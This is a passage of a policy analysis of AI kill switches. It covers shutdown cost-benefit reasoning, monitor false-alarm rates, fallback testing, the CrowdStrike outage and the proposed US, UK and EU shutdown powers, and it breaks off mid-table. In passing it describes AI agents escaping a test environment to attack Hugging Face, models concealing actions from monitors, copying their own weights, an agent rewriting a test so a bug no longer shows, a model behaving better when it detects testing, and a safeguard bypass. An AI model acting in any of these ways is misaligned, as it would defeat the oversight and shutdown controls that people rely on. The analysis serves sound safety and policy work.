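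OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model with a sound safety case for training could still need a separate one before employees or customers use it.

### Whether a mandatory switch should come first

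Some supporters of legislation could reply that a switch should come first because it is the easiest safeguard to enforce. An inspector can order a stop and time the result without settling how to measure alignment. A switch may also help with dangers nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a kill switch would not by itself make AI secure, but would set an emergency baseline and let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' claims.

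Other safeguards are hard to measure and much harder to check than a 35-second stop, which supports this argument. By 1 December, OpenAI had proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a capability threshold. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

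But an easy test may cover only a small part of the problem. A company with a perfect switch could pass every inspection while its monitoring missed half of all dangerous events. With the same containment as before, it would have 0.5 accidents a year, more than twice as many as a company whose switch and monitoring each fail one time in ten. Inspectors also cannot establish that managers will use the switch when doing so is expensive.

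Inspectors can test other safeguards too. They can try to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated training cluster and run a simulated attack to see whether monitoring detects it. OpenAI already uses its strongest models to attack its own containment continuously, so a regulator could require such tests and have an independent team repeat them. These tests are harder to design than a timed shutdown test, and passing them would not prove that a cleverer attack would fail.

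Requiring a kill switch could still be a sensible first rule, because many organisations lack a tested one and the requirement is simple to write, but it should not be the only rule. A better test would be an unannounced drill that measures the time from when a simulated agent starts misbehaving to its last output. This would test detection, the decision to shut down and the switch together, so a company could not pass by improving only the switch.

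### Whether a switch encourages laxity

If managers believe a kill switch lets them stop anything, they may spend less on containment or approve riskier experiments, an effect economists call risk compensation. Some arguments for the switch depend on a similar effect. Beall's comparison with brakes implies that developers with a switch will go faster, and Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that the right safeguards can make organisations more willing to invest. Wider use creates more opportunities for accidents, even if companies remain careful.

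No study seems to have measured whether having a kill switch leads people to take more risks with AI. The evidence from road safety is mixed. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that riskier driving had offset the benefits of American car-safety rules. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that seat belts reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers who wore them took more risks. Neither result transfers directly to AI, because a driver who takes more risks may be hurt, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident may fall on outsiders.

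OpenAI's experience offers mixed evidence on whether relying on one safeguard leads a company to neglect others. Before the Hugging Face attack, its monitoring did not cover all the work in which models used tools, and the company later concluded that it should not rely on isolated environments alone. Confidence in containment may have made broader monitoring seem less urgent, but OpenAI has not said so. After the attack, it built a new switch, Control Room, and also strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training. The switch did not replace the other safeguards, although a company under that much scrutiny is not typical.

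In the worked example, containment alone leaves one accident a year, and adding monitoring and a switch reduces this to 0.19. For laxity to cancel that benefit, containment would have to fail about 53% of the time instead of 10%, or the number of dangerous events would have to rise from 10 to about 53 a year. Smaller lapses still matter, since doubling containment's failure rate would double the number of accidents.

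A regulator could adapt the rule in ISO 13850 so that a developer could not use its kill switch to justify weaker containment or monitoring.

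## What a shutdown costs and how dependent services survive it

When a developer stops a model, its customers bear much of the harm. A hospital may lose its appointment system and a bank its fraud checks in the same minute, though neither did anything wrong. They may also struggle to recover their financial losses. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* quotes a contract term that appears to exclude the supplier's liability for losses "that Customer may incur because of a Service Suspension".

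### How one shutdown reaches many services

Suppose a bank buys a fraud checker, a chatbot and a programming assistant from three software companies. If all three products call the same model, one shutdown stops them together. The bank may not know that they share a model, because it has no contract with the model's developer. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that closing a data centre could also interrupt trading systems, settlement and market data together, because they may share infrastructure. Small firms are probably more exposed than large ones. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that small firms are likely to depend on the same few frontier models, while large firms can afford a wider range.

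The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published figures on this dependence in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that answered their survey, 86% used AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives the details:

| Measure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 39% |
| Systems of high importance to the firm that came from outside suppliers | 53% |
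| Relationships with model suppliers that involved the three largest | 54% |
| Relationships with cloud suppliers that involved the three largest | 79% |

Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), outside suppliers accounted for a third of AI uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the group of respondents has changed since then, that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 firms, and that the results don't describe the whole sector.

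These figures count suppliers and systems, so they do not show how long a payment service could run without its model, and they are not a guide to hospitals or power companies. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) knew of no organisation that could track the availability of American health technology in near-real time. Officials who ordered a shutdown might therefore not know which hospitals had lost a service.

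Automated work is especially hard to replace if the people who used to do it have left. Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 5,000 invoices a day and the two remaining clerks can handle 200. A ten-day shutdown leaves a backlog of 48,000. If the agent can process 6,000 a day when it returns, it needs another 48 days to clear the backlog while keeping up with new invoices. British financial firms are not yet in this position with most of their agents, because people still make and carry out the decisions. Lewis Silkin reports that only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

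A shutdown can also deprive security teams of their tools. Financial firms use frontier models to find weaknesses in their systems, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. If a government stops a model because attackers are misusing it, defenders lose it as well, while an attacker with a stolen copy can carry on. The shutdown might therefore increase the harm. Hugging Face had a milder form of this problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. Mondaq suggests building security tools from interchangeable parts, which makes it easier to switch to another model.

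### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which now sells one of the agent kill switches described earlier, accidentally crashed millions of its customers' computers. Its security program, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small configuration files that describe new methods of attack.

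CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of file whose definition listed 21 values, when Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the mismatch caused no trouble in testing or in use. The new file required Falcon to compare the 21st value with a specific one. Falcon read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked files before release missed the problem because it was also written for 21 values.

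CrowdStrike's faulty update was live for 78 minutes, based on the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Tully and colleagues write that someone had to work on each affected machine directly. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that over 97% of Windows sensors (installed copies of Falcon) were online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had recovered by each date was lower.

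Tully and colleagues detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly supported patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most of the services whose recovery they timed returned within six hours, but 8% took more than two days. They monitored the hospitals' systems over the internet, so they could not tell whether staff had found other ways to work. Parametrix (2024), which sells insurance against such outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of this.

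The CrowdStrike outage shows how much damage one company can do through a channel that reaches every customer at once. The company has since begun sending new files to a small group of machines first and watching for problems before sending them to the rest. The operator of a kill switch should do the same with routine changes to the switch's software, although in an emergency it may have to send the stop order everywhere immediately.

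A model shutdown would probably be easier to reverse than the CrowdStrike outage, because customers would still have working computers and the developer could restore access centrally. But CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in little over an hour, whereas the developer of a dangerous model might need weeks to find the fault and show that it was fixed. Cyberattacks may be a better guide to how long a shutdown would last. When an attack forces hospitals to use manual procedures, the hospitals use them for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

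The financial losses aren't directly comparable either, because a crashed computer stops everything its owner was doing on it, while losing a model stops only the work that used it. The outage also prevented no harm, so it can help estimate the cost of a shutdown but not the benefit.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

An operator with an alarm in front of it can compare the harm a shutdown would probably prevent with what the shutdown would cost. It should consider shutting down when

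*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the alarm is true, *H* is the harm if it is true and nobody acts, *e* is the share of that harm the shutdown would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping. The operator incurs *C* even if the alarm is false. Delay reduces *e*. When OpenAI stopped its first agents on 19 July, *e* was zero for the data stolen from Hugging Face, because the theft was already over.

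If several responses pass this test, the operator should choose the one with the largest net benefit, *p* × *e* × *H* − *C*. Suppose *H* is $10 billion, throttling the model costs $5 million and prevents 25% of the harm, and a full shutdown costs $50 million and prevents 40%.

| Chance that the alarm is true | Net benefit of throttling | Net benefit of full shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | −$2.5m | −$46m |
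| 1% | $20m | −$10m |
| 2% | $45m | $30m |
| 3% | $70m | $70m |
| 10% | $245m | $350m |

Throttling is worthwhile above a probability of 0.2%, because 0.2% × 25% × $10 billion is $5 million. A full shutdown is better than doing nothing above 1.25%, but it is better than throttling only above 3%, where preventing an extra 15% of the harm is worth more than the extra $45 million it costs. An operator who compared a full shutdown only with doing nothing would therefore also use it between 1.25% and 3%, where throttling is better.

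*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a simpler threshold for catastrophic incidents. A containment measure is justified when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the measure itself, to within an order of magnitude. The measures range from isolating particular systems to cutting off networks and, in extreme cases, electricity. This threshold makes sense if the incident is certain to be real and the measure will stop most of the harm. But the framework does not cover detection or verification, and most alarms are uncertain. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being true and a shutdown would avert 40% of the harm, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 250 times the damage the shutdown would do.

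### Why most alarms may be false

A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones. In a million sessions with ten bad ones, it will flag about ten bad sessions and about 1,000 good ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct (9.9 ÷ 1,010). These error rates are assumptions, but most alarms will be wrong whenever bad sessions are much rarer than false alarms.

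If 1% of alerts in the example reflect a real danger, throttling the model is justified but a full shutdown is not. Shutting the model down after every alert would mean about 100 shutdowns for each real danger, costing $5 billion to avert $4 billion of harm. Throttling it after every alert would cost $500 million and avert $2.5 billion of harm. If the danger is confined to the flagged session, pausing that session is better still.

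The operator should also use the time gained by throttling to investigate the alarm. Suppose an hour is enough to settle whether it is true, and a full shutdown after that hour would still avert 35% of the harm in total. Throttling first and shutting down only if the alarm proves true has a net benefit of $29.5 million, compared with $20 million for throttling alone. It stops being better if the delay reduces the share averted below about 26%. An hour is much too long for an agent that could do most of its damage in ten minutes.

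A second monitor can give an answer sooner. If it confirms 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about nine true alerts and ten false ones remain. The chance that a confirmed alert is true rises to 47%, which easily justifies a full shutdown. But two monitors built on similar models may make the same mistakes. If the second confirms 30% of the false alerts, that chance is only 2.9%, and throttling is still slightly better.

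The same alert is also more likely to be true during a known attack. If 1,000 of the million sessions are bad instead of ten, about half of all alerts are true, so an operator could reasonably have one rule for ordinary days and a stricter one for emergencies.

Automatic responses need to cause little disruption and be easy to reverse because false alarms will often trigger them. Gruetzemacher recommends pre-installed circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as a group of agents interacting too fast for people to follow. Like trading halts on a stock exchange, they act without approval and reset quickly. He reserves the most drastic measures for an AI system that deliberately resists control, and would have people authorise each step.

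### How uncertainty about the harm changes the choice

Nobody will know *H* precisely during an emergency. In the example, with a 1% chance that the alarm is true, neither response is worthwhile if *H* is below $2 billion, throttling is better between $2 billion and $30 billion, and full shutdown is better above $30 billion. An estimate of $10 billion could therefore be off by a factor of three in either direction without changing the decision.

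Small chances of extreme harm can change the decision, though. Suppose *H* has a 90% chance of being $1 billion and a 10% chance of being $500 billion. The rule should use the average, about $51 billion, which supports a full shutdown, rather than the most likely figure, $1 billion, which supports doing nothing. An operator who plans only for the most likely case will react too weakly to rare disasters.

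This reasoning is open to abuse, because an official can justify almost any shutdown by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Shutdowns can also be extremely expensive. If a full shutdown had a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion failure in essential services, its expected cost would rise from $50 million to $150 million. It would then be better than throttling only if the alarm had at least about a 10% chance of being true. Anyone who includes unlikely catastrophes that a shutdown could prevent should look equally hard for those it could cause. A long shutdown also costs more than a short one, so *C* should account for the time needed to make the system safe again.

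### Keeping essential services running

Services that depend on AI can reduce the harm from a shutdown in several ways, each with drawbacks.

| Measure | Main cost | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency register | Staff time to keep it current | A supplier changes models without telling customers |
| Second supplier | Another contract, integration and testing | Both suppliers use the same model or cloud company |
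| Local or earlier model | Hardware, maintenance and weaker performance | It has the same fault or poorer safeguards |
| Manual procedure | Training and enough staff | Work is slower and people make more mistakes |
| Staged shutdown by sector | Separate controls and a list of priority users | The dangerous agent uses a priority account |
| Joint exercise | Staff time and some planned disruption | The test is too small to reveal shared weaknesses |

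An organisation should start with a register of its AI dependencies, because it cannot plan for one it doesn't know about. Guccione advises recording which critical processes use AI, which suppliers they rely on, and which data and systems are connected to them. The organisation then has to ask its suppliers which models they use, and update the register when the answer changes.

For each process, managers can set what Pivot Point Security (2026) calls a minimum continuity objective, the lowest acceptable level of service during a disruption. The wholesaler might decide that it must pay its 200 most urgent invoices each day, which its two clerks could do by hand. Hospitals already have manual procedures for computer failures, but Tully and colleagues note that staff are often poorly prepared to use these procedures and that using them is associated with more medical errors.

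Pivot Point Security recommends a downloaded open-weight model as a fallback because it keeps running whatever happens to the original supplier. However, the organisation must have the hardware to run it or rent that hardware from a company that the shutdown does not affect. The consultancy EY recommends considering a mix of hosted, open-weight and local models and assessing the alternatives against the same standards. Each additional model needs security updates and someone who knows how to run it.

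A backup supplier that can absorb one customer may fail if every customer switches to it at once. If a company that handles 40% of requests stops its model and its customers all turn to a rival that handles 20%, the rival's load triples. The rival would have to ration access, and essential services might have no priority. A joint exercise with developers, cloud companies, customers and regulators could reveal this problem, whereas a drill in one organisation could not. According to Legal 500, the FCA told firms in October 2026 to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that the regulator proposed no new rules.

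Shutting down sector by sector gives the services that would suffer most extra time to switch over. Suppose essential services account for 10% of the model's use but $30 million of the $50 million cost of a full shutdown. If the danger is spread evenly, stopping everyone else first averts 36% of the harm for $20 million. This is the best choice when the chance that the alarm is real is between about 1.4% and 7.5%. But the danger may not be spread evenly. An attacker with a stolen hospital password would keep access throughout the first stage, so the operator should restrict what essential services' accounts can do during that stage.

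A firm can estimate how much to spend on preparation. If there is a 5% chance each year of a shutdown that would cost it $2 million, a plan that prevents three-quarters of the loss is worth up to $75,000 a year. Most firms would ignore the benefit to everyone else, which may be larger. In the earlier example, suppose that good fallbacks cut the cost of a full shutdown from $50 million to $15 million. A full shutdown would then be better than throttling if the chance that the alarm is true were above 0.67%, rather than 3%, so the monitor's 1% alert would be enough to justify it. Gruetzemacher argues similarly that a society's leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and power. He considers food supplies one of the easiest places to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe.

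### Whether the fallback has the same fault

Switching to a fallback restores the service but can also restore the danger, depending on what went wrong. If the cause was a stolen password or an overly broad permission, any model given the same access may cause the same trouble, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July. A training fault is more likely to affect an earlier version of the same model than a model from another company, although different companies may train on similar data.

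Some faults affect several models. GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model both took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so replacing one with the other would not have been safe. Hidden instructions on a web page may also work on more than one model. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, plain-language texts worked across models far better than the optimised string did, so changing models is probably less effective against a plain-language attack.

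The operator can test the fallback by replaying the events that led to the shutdown. The operator should give the fallback the same instructions and tools in an isolated environment, with dummy accounts and fresh credentials, and vary the details so that the test covers more than one sequence of events. If the original model misbehaved in 5% of replays, 59 replays without misbehaviour would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate that high in the fallback. If the original's rate was one in a thousand, the operator would need about 3,000 clean replays. Even then, the fallback might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in service.

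A fault shared by both models can easily cancel the advantage of a cheap fallback. With the $15 million shutdown and a 1% alert, shutting down has a net benefit of $25 million, compared with $20 million for throttling. The two options are equal if the fallback has a 12.5% chance of causing the same harm. Above that, the operator should throttle the original model instead. Since 3,000 replays may take longer than a hospital can wait, operators should test likely fallbacks against known faults in advance. In an emergency, they can start an untested fallback with read-only access and have a person approve every action, then restore its other permissions as the test results come in.

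## Proposed laws that would let governments order a shutdown

So far, companies have made most decisions to stop AI systems. Several proposed laws would let a government order a shutdown, and the European Union already has this power over some models. The laws differ most in what must happen before officials may act and in what a company can do if it disagrees.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The proposal before the U.S. Congress applies to companies that operate a covered model, or a system containing one, and offer that technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. A company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Organisations that provide a model only for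 personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Under the sales threshold, a company whose sales jumped from $400 million to $5 billion during 2027 would have no duties until January 2028. Whether a model meets the cost threshold would depend on the price of cloud computing, which the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine. A model that took 40 million chip-hours to develop costs $120 million at $3 an hour but only $80 million at $2, and the bill does not specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price. The secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

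The same agency would write the rules on the shutdown abilities each company must maintain, from suspending one account to stopping the whole model. The announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu also lists throttling as a required ability, but the bill's text only requires the secretary to consider mandating throttling and the other parts of the graduated response.

The secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident". Any of four events would qualify, provided it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses):

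- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

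Only the second event has a minimum level of harm, and the fourth could cover a wide range of incidents. The bill's examples are serious, such as a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but the list is not exhaustive. If a programming agent is told to fix a bug and instead rewrites the test so that the bug no longer shows, it has pursued a goal nobody intended. Read literally, the bill makes this a covered incident, which the company must report within 15 days of learning about it. The secretary could hardly justify a full shutdown, because an order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. But a company with thousands of such agents might have to file many reports.

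Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident has occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof for this determination and no time limit for the order. The company must then preserve the evidence, confirm that it has complied, and, as far as practicable, tell users and operators about the order and how it might affect them. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

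A company could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or up to $20 million a day for breaking the provisions on emergency orders. The higher penalty would be ruinous for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its models. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might lose less by paying the penalty than by stopping. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a court could then order the company to comply.

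An exception for minor faults may be wider than its drafters intended. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the exception means a company whose switch failed during an emergency would owe no penalty if it repaired the switch within that period.

A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to decide, and the request counts as refused if there is no answer by then. A company that files at the last moment could therefore wait a week and never receive a reason. The company also has 60 days to ask the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the secretary's answer first. Federal courts can generally postpone an agency's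 action while they review it, so the court might suspend an order before the secretary decides.

Only the company under the order could use these procedures, not others affected by it, such as a hospital that had lost its appointment system. The bill also has no compensation clause. A company could try to claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but courts have often rejected such claims when officials were acting to prevent a public danger.

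The bill was still in committee on 26 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### Hard cases under the American text

The definition of a covered company refers to revenue from "such technology" and to other people's access to it. If "such technology" means one particular model, a developer would have no duties for an unreleased model, because that model has no revenue or outside users. If it means covered models in general, a company that sells one would have to be able to stop all its covered models, including unreleased ones. The second reading is more plausible, because the shutdown rules apply to any "covered technology of such covered entity". On either reading, the law would not cover a laboratory that had spent $1 billion on computing power but sold nothing. The secretary could try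 to close this gap when updating the definitions, but a company might argue in court that the new definition exceeded what Congress had authorised.

The exclusion for testing is a more serious problem because it may cover the Hugging Face attack, which the sponsors say the bill addresses. The attack began during ExploitGym, a structured test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

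An order would still have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, also allows 15 days for most incident reports, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The American bill has no such exception. Official checks inside OpenAI might have been more useful, because an inspector could perhaps have found the version of the research model that the company overlooked until 29 July.

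The secretary could not order a shutdown until a covered incident had occurred. For example, tests might show that a model on sale can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and intelligence officers might believe that a group is about to use it. If nobody had been hurt, and the model had concealed nothing and followed its users' instructions, the secretary could not act. The bill mentions "credible risk" only where it describes the graduated response that companies might have to build. A company might therefore have to be able to throttle its model before an incident, but the secretary could not order it to do so. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill as letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, which is a broader power than the text gives.

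However, the order power also covers some cases where harm has not yet happened. If an agent copied its own weights without permission, for example, the secretary could act before the copy had done anything. The bill therefore deals better with a model that escapes than with one that does what a dangerous customer asks. The Frontier Act's test of "imminent catastrophic risk" would fit the pathogen case better, although the act concerns AI development more than models already in service.

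Whether the bill covers a company offering an open-weight model depends largely on how people get access to the model. A developer that offers it through its own API could be covered if it earned enough. A developer that only publishes the weights probably could not, because a download is not much like an API or a hosted service. A large cloud company that runs the model for customers might be covered even if another company trained it. The secretary could then order several big hosts to stop, but small hosts and private copies would keep running. The bill directs the secretary to consider how a developer makes its weights available when updating the definitions, so CISA could extend the law to more developers, though they still could not recall downloaded copies.

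The sponsors also cite the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The episode would probably not be a covered incident, because the researchers' work looks like red-teaming and a model that helps a user who has bypassed its safeguards is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own. Officials who wanted to suspend the same models again might still have to rely on export law.

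### The British "last-resort powers"

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (*Alex Sobel's amendment*, UK Parliament, 2026). Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent. The clause would only allow later regulations to create the shutdown power, so a government that opposed the power could choose not to make those regulations.

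If it did make them, the Secretary of State could direct a shutdown on reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Someone or something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network.
- An AI system has caused or contributed to this, whether it acted autonomously or not.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the country's defence, intelligence or national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. A minister could act before the catastrophe happened, for example if an agent had broken into the systems that control an electricity network but no one had lost power yet. Knowing only that an attack was about to begin would not be enough, because there would be no compromise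 yet.

The British test covers misuse better than the American one because it applies whether the AI system acted on its own or a criminal directed it. A hacker's use of a jailbroken model could therefore qualify. The test covers unreleased models less well because the AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. An internal research model would fall outside the clause even if it had broken into a British hospital's computers. The minister could not avoid this limit by closing the whole data centre, because the same definition of an emergency applies.

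Data-centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment, hold regular exercises and provide the minister with secure communication channels. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Breaking these rules would be a criminal offence. The duties would also cover data centres used for training, although a training run on its own would not meet the test for an emergency. The American bill has no equivalent requirement for exercises.

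The minister would have to give Parliament a report with the reasons for a direction as soon as reasonably practicable, and within seven days. The minister would also have to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause gives neither House a vote to cancel the direction and sets no expiry date for it.

The clause sets out a separate process for enforcement against an operator suspected of breaking the rules, and none of it applies to a shutdown direction. Under that process, regulations could let the minister close premises, turn off systems or take other action needed to control the risk. The minister would then have to give the operator written reasons and explain its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation.

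Under the clause, a data centre could ask the High Court for compensation if officials turned off its systems after it failed to install the required equipment. A data centre that followed every rule and shut down when the minister told it to could not, even if it lost just as much income. It could seek judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision, but courts rarely award damages in such cases just because a decision was unlawful. If the drafters wanted the court to supervise shutdowns, they should have extended its powers to the minister's directions as well.

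### The Lords version and the government's alternative

The Commons did not add the clause to the bill, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version in the Lords. *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026) gives the text as of 26 August and lists Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding as supporters. The revised version extends the duties beyond data-centre operators to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. This makes the power more practical, because the company that runs a model can stop it without closing a data centre. The maximum penalty for breaking the rules is two years in prison, a fine, or both.

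The revision also introduced some errors. The new penalties became subsection 6 and the enforcement powers moved to subsection 7, but the duty to notify operators of their right to go to court still refers to subsection 6. Read literally, the duty now applies when someone is punished and not when officials close premises. A British court can correct an obvious drafting mistake, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), but it would be safer for Parliament to fix the numbering. The words limiting the power to emergencies now appear in the paragraph on AI systems, so a lawyer could argue that a minister may close a data centre when there is no emergency, although the explanatory note shows that this was not the intention.

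Two other proposals in the same list would have allowed officials to act before an incident. Clement-Jones suggested letting the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards for frontier systems whose capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities. The institute could inspect those systems and suspend or restrict any that did not meet the standards. Kidron would have required some AI products to get the institute's approval before going on sale in Britain. Developers would have had to show that their products could not cross certain "red lines", which included evading shutdown. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that it has one, so few frontier models might have passed.

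On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. A week later, Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relayed a BBC report that the government had rejected the emergency switch, mainly because the same models would remain available abroad. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* quoted the government's summary that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

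On 12 October, the government said it would explore strengthening the bill to protect essential services from emerging AI risks. It also planned to examine how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents occur and preventing repeats. The government would set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

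*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, gives a fuller account of the amendment. The government could inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, even if the developer was based abroad. Neither account mentions an emergency shutdown power. The amendment would therefore improve the government's ability to investigate incidents, but it would not substitute for the shutdown power that Clement-Jones wanted. It was due for debate on Monday 26 October, which Smith expected to be the only real chance to scrutinise it before the bill's final stages.

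### California and the European Union

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to put in place the ability to shut it down fully. A model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. The shutdown had to stop training and every copy and derivative under the developer's control. This would have dealt with two of the hard cases, because the duty applied before release and excluded copies the developer did not control. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked for a court order, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

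Newsom argued in his veto message that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both criticisms apply to the AI Kill Switch Act, which has the same $100 million cost threshold. The expert study he ordered on 18 September 2026 does not require any company to build a switch, though it could lead to a new bill.

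The European Commission has the broadest power already in law. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and they include the models behind the main chatbots. The Commission can also request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. It can fine a provider that does not comply with a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

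The Commission's procedure is better suited to a regulatory dispute than to an emergency. It can begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although the Commission can shorten or skip this step in urgent cases. Article 93 does not require a provider to maintain a technical means of shutting down its model, so a provider that agreed to withdraw its model might still lack a quick way to do it.

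### The three powers compared

The table compares the American and British proposals with the Commission's existing power to restrict or withdraw a model. The British column describes Sobel's clause, because the Lords version leaves most of these points unchanged.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | New clause 12 (UK) | AI Act, Article 93 (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An AI-related compromise of a network poses a catastrophic risk | Restriction or withdrawal is necessary and appropriate |
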